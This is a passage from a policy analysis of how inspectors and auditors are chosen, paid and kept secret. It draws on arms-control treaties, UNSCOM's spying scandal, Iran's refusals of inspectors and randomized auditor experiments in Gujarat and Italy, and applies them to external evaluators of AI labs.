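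Under the remaining agreements, two rivals inspect each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and the Federation of American Scientists has put the treaty's inspection protocol online. START I (1991) and New START (2010), which limited long-range nuclear weapons, followed a similar pattern.

| Agreement | Who proposes inspectors | Who may refuse them, and how fast | Nationality | Secrecy after the job |
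|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA template | The IAEA's director general | The inspected state answers within 30 days and may object at any later time | No bar, but the IAEA tells the state each inspector's nationality | The agency may not pass information to any state or person, apart from its board and staff who need it. No end date |
| Additional Protocol | The IAEA's director general, once the board has approved the person | The inspected state has three months. Silence counts as acceptance | No bar | The agency must keep a strict confidentiality regime that covers staff contracts |
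| Chemical Weapons Convention | The OPCW's secretariat | The inspected state has 30 days. Silence counts as acceptance. Later objections take effect after 30 days | No bar on routine visits. After an accusation, no citizens of the accusing or the accused state | A lasting duty of silence, plus a personal secrecy agreement that runs for five years after employment |
| Test-Ban Treaty | Member states and the director-general | As under the Chemical Weapons Convention | No citizens of the requesting or the inspected state | The rules on choosing inspectors set no term |
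| INF Treaty | The inspecting government | The inspected government, within 20 days | Only citizens of the inspecting country | A lasting duty of silence, which the inspecting government can lift |
| START I and New START | The inspecting government | The inspected government may object to names on the list | Only citizens of the inspecting country | As under the INF Treaty |

### How far refusal can go

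Under the IAEA template, the agency needs the state's consent to each inspector and has to propose somebody else if the state objects. The only limit on this power in FAS's copy of the template is that the director general can refer repeated refusals to the agency's Board of Governors, a committee of member states, if they would impede inspections. The template sets no threshold for the number of refusals. A state can also block an inspector by not replying, because inspectors cannot start until the state accepts them.

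The Additional Protocol reversed that default, so a state that does nothing for three months has accepted the inspector. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), states that join also agree to issue inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Without this rule, a government that had formally accepted an inspector could delay the visa before every visit.

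The chemical weapons rules limit refusal most carefully. A state may object to an inspector at any time, but the objection takes 30 days to take effect, and once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state may not ask for anyone on that team to be removed. States must also accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to rotate them. The IAEA template's rules on designating inspectors have no such cut-off for objections, and the agency's notice of a routine visit includes the inspectors' names, so a state could object after seeing them. At plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, that notice comes at least 24 hours ahead.

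In the lottery example, refusals had to be few as well as early, but none of these treaties limits their number. The treaties rely on the inspecting body to complain to its member states when refusals exclude too many good inspectors, and the member states must then decide whether to challenge the refusals.

The INF Treaty limited the effect of refusing inspectors by allowing long lists of them. Each side could list up to 200 people, and most visiting teams had at most ten members, so striking a few names would have achieved little. START I allowed 400 inspectors and another 300 people for permanent monitoring. Its protocol, as published by FAS, also limited each change to the list to 30 inspectors, which kept either side from replacing its whole corps at once.

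The INF protocol also allowed a government to remove an inspector it had already accepted, but only on stated grounds, such as breaking the inspection rules or having committed a crime in the country. The inspected government decided for itself whether the grounds applied, and if it decided they did, the other side had to withdraw the inspector at once. The prospect of retaliation probably restrained both governments, since each had inspectors in the other's country.

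### Why some treaties exclude rivals and others require them

The strictest exclusion applies to challenge inspections, in which one state accuses another of cheating and asks for a visit. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (FAS's copy) bars citizens of both states from the team, and the Test-Ban Treaty has the same rule for its inspections. Inspectors from either state might want to steer the inspection toward the finding that suits their country, so the rule is aimed at preventing this as much as spying.

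This rule leaves gaps in the defence against spying. Citizens of the accusing state's closest allies may serve on the team, and the accusing state may send an observer, who can stay in touch with that state's embassy during the visit. The chemical weapons rules therefore protect secrets mainly by controlling what inspectors see. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to some areas. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation.

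These rules use chance to decide what inspectors look at, but officials choose the inspectors. In a sensitive complex, inspectors may be asked to pick a certain percentage of the buildings to inspect, and the state does not know in advance which ones. The IAEA may also carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. The OPCW's director-general, however, selects the members of a challenge inspection team from a list. The director-general can match inspectors' skills to the site, which a simple lottery could not do, but the inspected state has to trust the director-general's judgement.

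The IAEA and the OPCW do not bar anyone from routine inspections because of nationality. But both bodies tell the state each proposed inspector's nationality, and the state can refuse an inspector without giving a reason. A government can therefore privately exclude all citizens of a rival by refusing each one who is proposed. Practice may differ a good deal from the written rule, and outsiders see only the rule unless one side complains.

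### Secrecy after the assignment

The OPCW has the most developed commitment for inspectors after their assignments end. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* bars former inspectors indefinitely from revealing confidential information to unauthorised people. Every staff member also signs a standard secrecy agreement, published by the OPCW (2015), that lasts for five years after they leave. The annex does not explain why the two periods differ. The treaty may be meant to state a permanent principle, and the secrecy agreement to give the organisation something definite to enforce while the information is fresh.

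The OPCW's director-general must investigate if a state alleges a leak or if there is enough sign of one. Staff who leaked face disciplinary measures, and in serious cases the director-general may waive their immunity so that a court can try them. Much of this is less effective against former inspectors, who have no OPCW job to lose. If an inspector leaked secrets to their own government, that government has little reason to prosecute.

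The IAEA's template makes the agency responsible for confidentiality. Governments saw that this duty would matter more as inspectors gained wider access. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) records that, while negotiating the Additional Protocol, the board wanted strict confidentiality to cover both the information inspectors gathered and the whole verification process. When the agency presented its confidentiality rules in March 1997, board members broadly endorsed them but asked the agency to strengthen them.

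The INF Treaty barred inspectors from disclosing what they had learned "except with the express permission of the inspecting Party", so an American inspector needed permission from Washington, not from Moscow. The rule kept secrets from newspapers and third countries, but the treaty's negotiators knew that the inspector's own government could learn everything the inspector had learned.

None of these rules bars inspectors from taking particular jobs after they leave. That omission probably did little harm in arms control, where few private employers wanted to hire inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on advanced AI. They add that the OPCW, which limits its inspectors to seven years of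 service, already suffers from a brain drain.

### Living beside the rival's missile factory

The INF Treaty went furthest in admitting a rival's inspectors. Each side could station up to 30 of them permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. Lifflander (2012), in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, recalls that the Soviet Union sent 30 people to live in Utah from June 1988. At the Hercules plant, which had made the American Pershing II missile, they checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile. The Americans chose the plant that had made the Soviet SS-20, in Votkinsk, a town near the Urals that was then closed to foreigners. Their inspectors lived beside the plant for thirteen years.

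The rules were designed for inspectors who would look for whatever they could see, so neither government had to trust the other's inspectors not to spy. Escorts could accompany them. On arrival, the host side examined their equipment and impounded anything unrelated to the inspection. The equipment then went into a store that neither side could open alone. On short visits to other sites, inspectors could not use their own cameras. They asked an escort to take the picture with an instant camera that produced two prints, one for each government. Resident inspectors could telephone their embassy and, with permission, travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant, but only for leisure.

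The size of missiles made it easier to limit what inspectors saw. An inspector can rule out a small crate from the outside without learning what is in it. The treaty allowed inspectors into spaces big enough to hide a banned missile or one of its stages and kept them out of most others. Votkinsk was also the factory with the sensor that Coe and Vaynman describe. An inspector who has to talk to engineers about how they trained a model cannot be kept from the details in the same way.

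The citizenship rule had to be relaxed when the Soviet Union broke up. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *START and INF Treaty inspections* (2012), Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine divided the inspections of American sites among themselves, and Russians carried out most of those under START. The inspections continued even though the United States was receiving inspectors from four countries with different interests, so the system probably did not depend on knowing exactly where each inspector's loyalty lay.

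### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Argentine inspectors check Brazil's nuclear plants, and Brazilian inspectors check Argentina's, through an agency the two countries share. Both countries had built nuclear plants outside full international inspection, and each had wondered whether the other wanted a bomb. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in Rio de Janeiro. Most of its inspectors have regular jobs in their own country's nuclear sector and work for ABACC when it calls on them.

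This reverses the usual nationality rule, since the only people who may inspect a plant are those a conventional rule would exclude first. The other country's specialists have a strong reason to notice cheating, and the agency can still use experts from both countries. Each side also knows its own inspectors will soon visit the other's plants, so neither gains much from making inspections unpleasant.

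Inspectors from two friendly governments might overlook each other's violations, so the IAEA also inspects the plants and reaches its own conclusions, under an agreement that Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed in December 1991. In 2004 Brazil refused to give IAEA inspectors a full view of the uranium centrifuges at its Resende plant. It had screened them off to protect the design of its most valuable technology rather than rely on the inspectors' discretion. The two sides had to negotiate a way to check the plant without a full view of the centrifuges.

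ABACC is sometimes cited as proof that mutual inspection can build trust between rivals, which is doubtful because Argentina and Brazil had begun to reconcile before it existed. Civilian governments had replaced military ones in both countries during the 1980s, and their presidents had already visited each other's formerly secret enrichment plants. The two countries were also not racing each other by 1991. Mutual inspection may have sustained their reconciliation and made it believable to outsiders, but it did not have to overcome hostility like that between Washington and Moscow.

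### How common each model is

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University brought together about 60 arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and students to work for two days with its database of arms-control agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used records of 99 arrangements for checking compliance, from treaties dated 1959 to 2015. They sorted the arrangements by who inspects: the parties themselves, a new organisation that the treaty creates, or an existing organisation. They then compared treaties between two parties with treaties among many.

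In arrangements with only two parties, the parties themselves nearly always do the inspecting (58 of 61, as noted earlier). Organisations do the inspecting in 47% of the 38 multilateral arrangements, and the states themselves do it in the rest. Neutral international inspectors are therefore less typical than the IAEA's fame might suggest. Organisations use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other.

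A separate team at the same event studied what triggers an inspection. According to Uppsala University's summary, organisations handle 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenge verification but only 21% of arrangements overall. The team takes this as a sign that institutional credibility matters most when states are adversaries. It also found that organisations tend to get access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other look closely at particular items. This fits the experience at Votkinsk, where inspectors from a rival state could examine certain objects closely but not move around freely.

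The counts may reflect the size of the treaties rather than fear of bias. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that hundreds of states could not easily organise inspections of one another, so a treaty with many members needs an organisation whether or not its members fear bias. Challenge procedures are concentrated in such treaties. Thirteen cases are also very few, and arrangements from the same treaty are not independent, because the same negotiators wrote them together. The two teams also disagree on how many agreements the 99 arrangements come from, with one giving 33 and the other 31.

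More importantly for spying, the analysis counts what governments agreed to on paper and does not compare how many secrets leaked under each model. An arrangement might be common because it was cheap, or because no better one was politically possible. The formal rules may also go unused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to request challenge inspections of suspected states that have a powerful protector. No state requested one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its rule against using inspectors from the accusing or accused state was not tested in practice.

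### UNSCOM and American intelligence in Iraq

The best-documented case of spying through an inspection body comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had a small budget and no inspectors of its own, so governments lent it experts and usually kept paying them. Iraq had lost the war and had no treaty right to refuse any inspector.

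Iraq hid documents and equipment, often moving them shortly before inspectors arrived. From the mid-1990s UNSCOM tried to catch it doing so. Some inspectors carried scanners that recorded Iraqi radio traffic. UNSCOM could not decode and translate all the recordings itself, so it asked the United States, Britain and Israel for help. The same Iraqi office concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam Hussein, so recordings that could show where a missile part had gone might also show how to find him.

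Iraq accused American inspectors of spying well before the evidence came out. In the autumn of 1997 it demanded that they leave and then expelled them. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, withdrew most of the other inspectors because he refused to let Iraq choose his staff by nationality. The teams returned about a week later, after Russia mediated. In January 1998 Iraq blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer, calling him a spy and objecting that the team had too many Americans and Britons. By the end of October it had stopped cooperating with UNSCOM altogether. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British air strikes.

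On 6 January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that UNSCOM's work had helped American intelligence eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. The next day the *New York Times* cited American officials who acknowledged that American spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams. In March the *Washington Post* reported that American agents had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM.

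The participants gave conflicting accounts. The American government said publicly that it had helped UNSCOM, at UNSCOM's request, to find hidden weapons, and denied using the commission to try to bring down Saddam Hussein. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone. Ritter, who had resigned in August 1998, said that the United States had taken over the eavesdropping operation and kept much of what it learned. Rolf Ekéus, Butler's predecessor, told Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States and other Security Council members had pressed the inspectors for information that had little to do with disarmament, including Saddam Hussein's movements.

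Some of the intelligence work was a legitimate part of the inspection that UNSCOM had asked for, and some of it apparently exploited UNSCOM. The two would have looked the same to the Iraqi government. UNSCOM depended on foreign intelligence services for a scarce skill, which gave one of them an opportunity that no check on individual inspectors would have removed. Choosing inspectors by lottery would have done little good, because the problem was the equipment. A ban on Americans would have made the operation harder, but UNSCOM would still have needed somebody to analyse its recordings, and the services able to do that all belonged to governments with their own interests in Iraq.

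Iraq treated the reports as proof of its earlier claims and refused to let UNSCOM return. In December 1999, the Security Council passed Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The new inspectors were UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Their salaries came from Iraq's oil revenue. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat in charge, was willing to accept intelligence from governments but would not supply any in exchange.

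This reform changed who employed the inspectors but not the rules on their nationality, so Americans could still serve. That seems to address what had gone wrong better than a nationality restriction would, since the danger with officers on loan from an intelligence service comes from who gives them orders. The reform could not rule out that a UN employee was also secretly working for a government. It also meant that UNMOVIC could no longer rely on governments to supply trained specialists, and it spent much of its first years recruiting and training.

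It is hard to tell whether the reform made Iraq more trusting. Iraq rejected Resolution 1284 for almost three years and let inspectors in only in November 2002, when it faced a possible American invasion. By then the Security Council had also decided, in Resolution 1441, that UNMOVIC alone would choose its teams. In January 2003 Saddam Hussein publicly accused the new inspectors of intelligence work too. He may have believed the accusation or may have found it useful to make. After UNSCOM, many people outside Iraq would have thought it plausible.

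### Iran's refusals

In its dispute with the IAEA, by contrast, Iran used a right of refusal that it undoubtedly has. It has accepted inspections since 1974 under the *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions, Iran barred 38 inspectors, reportedly from countries that had backed them. The agency replied that it still had enough inspectors to do its work.

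Iran's refusals in 2023 did more damage. On 16 September, it withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Press reports citing diplomats put the number at eight, all French or German. Iran had already removed another inspector shortly before. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, described those refused in September as among its most experienced experts, with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" (Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*). Uranium enrichment was the activity that worried other governments most. Grossi said that Iran had now removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, and he condemned the step as "disproportionate and unprecedented". World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations* noted that Iran was formally allowed to take it.

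Iran's foreign ministry called the withdrawal a response to "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain (Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion*, 2023), and Iran did not at first accuse the inspectors of spying. That same week the four countries had led a call at the IAEA's board for Iran to cooperate immediately, including by explaining traces of uranium at undeclared sites (Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors*). In October Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said the inspectors had "politically oriented agendas", which is closer to an accusation of steering. He had also told Grossi in September not to expect progress on a separate monitoring agreement until sanctions were lifted (the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*).

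On this evidence, obstruction, or at least retaliation, explains Iran's 2023 decision better than a fear of spies. The withdrawal came within days of a diplomatic defeat, Iran itself linked it to the conduct of governments, and it removed the inspectors best able to understand Iran's enrichment plants. Iran offered no public evidence against any of them. A state that feared particular individuals could have raised its concerns with the agency and accepted equally skilled replacements.

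But Iran had reasons to fear what inspections revealed. Saboteurs had damaged its enrichment plants, and assassins had killed several of its nuclear scientists. A hostile government could benefit from inspections without having an agent among the inspectors, because the template lets the IAEA give its board specific information about inspections in a country, and the United States sits on the board. Removing a few French and German experts would not have kept that information from the board. If Iran wanted to keep its plants secret, removing them was a poor remedy, although it worked well enough as a protest.

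The template deals with repeated refusals by referring them to the board. This was of little use here because Iran was retaliating against pressure from members of that board. The agency tried to negotiate instead. In November 2024 Iran said it would consider admitting four additional experienced inspectors, but the board censured it soon afterwards and Iran did not accept them.

The dispute over individual inspectors then became a small part of a larger one over whether Iran would allow inspections at all. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites later that month. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attacks. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, and the IAEA's remaining inspectors left the country in early July. In September, Grossi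 and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on terms for resuming inspections. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites but not the bombed enrichment plants. After another critical board resolution in November 2025, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

### Telling a fear of spying from a pretext

Iraq's accusation in 1997 turned out to be at least partly true, and Iraq had also been obstructing inspectors for years for its own reasons. A true charge of spying therefore does not prove that spying is why a state refuses. Nor does an obvious political motive prove that the inspectors are innocent. Outsiders have to look at how a state uses its right: whether it objects before or after it knows the team, whether it accepts replacements of equal skill, and whether those it strikes have anything in common besides being good at their work. (A lab that can veto an evaluator's staff invites the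 same scrutiny.)

The historical record does not allow a reliable count of cases to replace judgments about motives. UNSCOM is one well-documented failure among several inspection bodies, and it became known because officials and former inspectors talked to reporters. Similar operations elsewhere may have stayed secret, or there may have been none. The successes of a nationality rule are even harder to observe. Turning away an inspector who would have spied has no visible result, and neither does turning away an honest one, except that the inspection loses a skilled person. Grossi could say what share of his most experienced team Iran had removed, but nobody could say how many leaks, if any, Iran had prevented.

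## Experiments on who chooses and pays the inspector

Leniency is a form of steering in which findings are too kind to the inspected party. It is easier to study than spying because someone else can repeat an inspector's measurements and compare the results. Economists did this with pollution auditors in India. Others looked for leniency in Italy by studying how municipal finances changed after mayors lost the power to pick their own auditors.

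### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit that would typically cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly. At that price, some auditors probably made up readings without measuring anything.

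The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network to which the economists belong, 240 plants stayed in the old system. For the other 233, chosen at random, four things changed:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
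- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

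Towards the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants in the old system without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

In the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while the repeat checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean, but the true share was 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings showed a plant within the limit when it was over.

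The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings, though auditors still reported too many plants just under the limit. The plants also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Nearly all of this drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator knew about them, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The size of the drop depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

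### What the experiment could separate

Nobody knows how much of this improvement came from random assignment. Duflo and colleagues introduced it together with the central payment and the repeat checks, and they say that 473 plants were too few to test each change separately.

The researchers could partly isolate the effect of the bonus for accuracy, because it began a year later. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling as plants cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses started. This suggests that paying for accuracy made auditors more honest, though something else may have changed at the same time. The evidence that the repeat checks helped is weaker. Audit firms that had recently had a client's readings checked became more accurate at plants in the old system, presumably because they realised that somebody might check those too.

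Several audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Better auditors joining the new system therefore do not fully explain the improvement. Neither does the auditors' higher income, since a firm could have spent the extra money on better work at all its plants.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and occasional checks do little to change that. If nobody checks the audits, a plant can bribe whichever auditor is randomly assigned to it. Auditors whose fees do not cover the measurements have a reason to skip them, however they were assigned. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

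The old system also shows that rotation can achieve little on its own. Auditors had to leave a plant after three years, but they still needed other plants to hire them.

### What happened in policy afterwards

Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012, but it needed the High Court's consent and made the first changes only in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that matches auditors with plants at random, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the match.

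The regulator did not introduce the repeat visits. As of 2019, officials were still reviewing the reports themselves, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, the organisation that supported the study. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain it. Gujarat has therefore been running a combination of measures that the experiment never tested, without the repeat visits that would show whether it works. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but made no changes.

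India has since written random assignment into its national rules. The Environment Audit Rules took effect on 29 August 2025, according to the legal publisher SCC Online. Registered auditors are to be assigned at random, according to Vision IAS's summary, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

### Italy's municipal auditors

Italy came closer to changing only the method of selection. Every municipality must have professional accountants check its budget. They serve for three years, advise on the budget while it is being drafted, review the final accounts and report to a national Court of Auditors. Until the reform, the municipal council chose the accountants and could reappoint them. In practice the mayor made the choice, because the mayor's party always had a majority on the council.

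In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the government replaced this choice with a lottery. A computer in the local office of the interior ministry draws three names for each post from a public list, and the municipality must take the first person who is eligible and willing. About a fifth of those drawn first decline, mostly because they live far away.

Each municipality switched only when its existing auditor's term ran out, between December 2012 and 2015. These dates had been set years earlier, and mayors could not move them. This made the reform a natural experiment, because the expiry dates, rather than a researcher, determined which municipalities switched first, and the dates were unrelated to municipal finances. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used data on 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015 to compare those that had switched with those still waiting.

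The lottery broke many ties between auditors and mayors. Before the reform, municipalities reappointed 57% of auditors for a second term, and nearly a third had an auditor who lived there. Both shares fell to about 1%. The share of auditors with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%.

Municipalities' net surplus, which excludes central government transfers and interest payments, then rose by about €16 per resident, or 8%, and their debt repayments rose by 8 to 9%. They collected over 20% more from the property tax on homes that their owners do not live in, and did not cut spending. The extra tax apparently came from pursuing evasion, since tax rates hardly changed and the gains were largest where more buildings had gone undeclared. Municipalities where police had investigated corruption also acknowledged more debts that they had kept off the books.

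| What changed | Gujarat experiment | Gujarat since 2015 | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | From the plant to a lottery | From the plant to a lottery | From the mayor to a lottery |
| Payment | Flat fee from a central pool | Fixed fee, paid by the plant | No change; national rules already limited fees |
| Repeat checks | 20% of readings | None on site by 2019 | None added |
| Pay for accuracy | In the second year | Not adopted | None |

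In Italy the inspected municipalities still paid their auditors, and the auditors' duties stayed the same, so the results suggest that taking away the power to choose can help even if nothing else changes. Data from before the reform support this. Mayors serve for five years and auditors for three, so some mayors inherited an auditor whom a predecessor had picked. Municipalities ran larger deficits in years when the sitting mayor had chosen the auditor.

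Even so, the study does not fully isolate the effect of the lottery, because the reform also took the choice of auditor away from mayors, almost ended reappointment and opened the profession to newcomers. A competent official choosing auditors by hand might have achieved much of the same improvement. Neither the Italian study nor the one in Gujarat compared a lottery with selection by an independent body.

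### Did the auditors get better or just more independent?

About 22,000 accountants joined the Italian list, and about 60% of them had never audited a municipality. They were about as old as the previous auditors and had worked in accounting for about as long. But the law required auditors to have had at least one earlier municipal appointment to enter the draw for a municipality of 5,000 people or more, and at least two for one above 15,000.

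In municipalities with fewer than 5,000 people, almost all the gains came from places that drew a newcomer. Larger municipalities could only draw auditors with municipal experience, and their finances also improved. Newcomers therefore explain part of the effect, but experienced auditors also seem to have done more once they worked for a mayor who had not chosen them.

A change in incentives probably explains some of this. The gains were larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term, and could still hope for reappointment, than where the previous auditor had been in a second. They were also concentrated in municipalities whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. The advantage of having no local friends seems to have outweighed the difficulty of learning about a municipality from a distance.

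In a newer summary of her study, Vannutelli reports that the effects increased with auditors' expertise. A lottery that ignored skill would therefore give up some of the benefit. She suggests there may be a trade-off between avoiding bias and having good information.

The original study had no access to the auditors' reports, so it could not observe their effort. Municipalities might have become more careful merely because they feared an unfamiliar auditor. *The value of information for regulatory enforcement* (Vannutelli, Ash and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap. It found that randomly assigned auditors reported more financial irregularities, especially in municipalities at high risk of default and where auditors had previously had strong local ties. The increase would probably not have been concentrated in the riskiest municipalities if the new auditors had just been harsher everywhere.

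### A second study with the opposite result

Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) also studied this reform in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest* and estimated that municipalities' reported surplus fell by €34 to €42 per resident. They still considered the reform a success. In their view, friendly auditors had let municipalities make their accounts look better than they were, and the lottery revealed their true finances.

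To test this, they used Benford's law, which says that in many natural sets of numbers, the first digit is 1 about 30% of the time and higher digits are progressively rarer. Invented figures often break this pattern. The reform made no difference to this measure across Italy as a whole, but accounts in the centre and south moved closer to the pattern. Mayors there had reappointed auditors more often before the reform.

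Vannutelli repeated the analysis and attributed the disagreement mostly to five regions with special autonomy, which the reform did not cover. Barone and colleagues included them for comparison, while Vannutelli left them out because they set their own budget rules. Her explanation seems better, partly because Barone and colleagues' own figures support it. They estimated that the surplus fell by €49 to €86 per resident relative to municipalities that never switched. When they compared only municipalities that switched at different times, the estimates ranged from a gain of €13 to a loss of €12. They also found that the surplus rose in municipalities with more than 15,000 people.

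The disagreement also shows how hard it is to judge inspectors without an independent measurement. In one study, better accounts count as evidence that the lottery worked, and in the other, worse accounts do. In Gujarat, the repeat checks settled the question by showing what the readings should have been.

### A lottery that insiders rigged

Official rules at Madagascar's main port required inspectors to be assigned at random, but customs officers got around them. VoxDev's *Corruption in Customs* (2022) notes that the country collects 48% of its tax revenue at the border, so an importer can gain a great deal from a friendly inspector. The researchers looked for inspectors and customs brokers who were paired more often than random assignment would produce.

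*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) found that the shipments in these suspicious pairings carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. The scheme cost about 3% of all taxes collected, and a few inspectors and brokers accounted for most of the loss. An earlier version, *Technology (Ab)use and Corruption in Customs* (2020), estimated that the shipments involved would have yielded 27% more tax without the scheme.

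The authorities then handed the assignments to a third party. This confirmed that the researchers' method worked, but those involved found a new way to manipulate the system, and the corruption returned. A draw that both sides can verify, like the one with published fingerprints described earlier, would make this kind of rigging harder. It would not help if staff could swap cases afterwards or control who was on duty, so someone would have to check that the inspectors who turn up are the ones whose names were drawn.

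A busy port handles enough shipments for a suspicious pattern to stand out, but with five labs and a few assignments a year, it might take years to tell whether the draws were rigged or the results were due to chance.

### How far the results apply to AI labs

The motive these studies examined also exists at AI labs as long as the labs decide which evaluators to admit, even if they pay them nothing. The Italian results on reappointment are probably the most relevant evidence, because the hope of a second term still seems to have mattered even though fees were already regulated.

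But AI evaluators may be less lenient than the auditors in Gujarat were. Everyone involved in Gujarat agreed that the reports were unreliable, while nothing comparable has come to light about the organisations that evaluate leading AI models. If few of their findings are false to begin with, random assignment is unlikely to reduce false findings by anything like 80%.

Random assignment also works best with many inspectors and many places to inspect. The Gujarat experiment began with 42 audit firms, and Italy had thousands of auditors and municipalities, so auditors almost never returned to the same place. If a lab's inspector were instead drawn from four organisations every four months, each organisation would have a 58% chance of working at that lab at least once within a year. The lab and its inspectors would know they would probably meet again soon, which leaves room for favours. Vannutelli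 points to a similar problem in American corporate auditing, where limits on how long auditors could serve had little effect because a few large firms dominate the market.

Changing inspectors often would also waste what they have learned about a lab. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and an evaluator may likewise need weeks to understand how a lab trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues add that a market with few audit firms can make auditors more careful of their reputations, though American experience suggests that this care is not enough without oversight.

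Repeat checks would be harder to apply to AI labs. A second team can measure the same chimney again and expect a similar number. It could also rerun a specific test on a saved copy of a model, and labs could allow this for a random sample of tests. But it could not easily repeat a judgement about whether a company's safety culture is deteriorating. Bonuses for agreeing with a second team on such judgements would be risky, because they would reward evaluators for guessing the common opinion.

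Making reports more honest changes behaviour only if somebody acts on them. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and Italy's Court of Auditors could open proceedings against a municipality. Even under threat of closure, about 30% of the plants in the Gujarat experiment filed no audit report in a given year. A lab that admits evaluators voluntarily could respond to random assignment by ending their access.

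A trial at AI labs could not settle these questions, because even 473 plants were too few to separate the effects of the package's parts, and there are only a handful of labs. For now, the evidence supports taking the choice of inspector away from the lab more strongly than it supports choosing one at random. Since so few people are qualified, an independent body could match inspectors to labs by skill, as the OPCW's director-general can for challenge inspections. This might achieve most of the benefit if labs and the public trusted that body.

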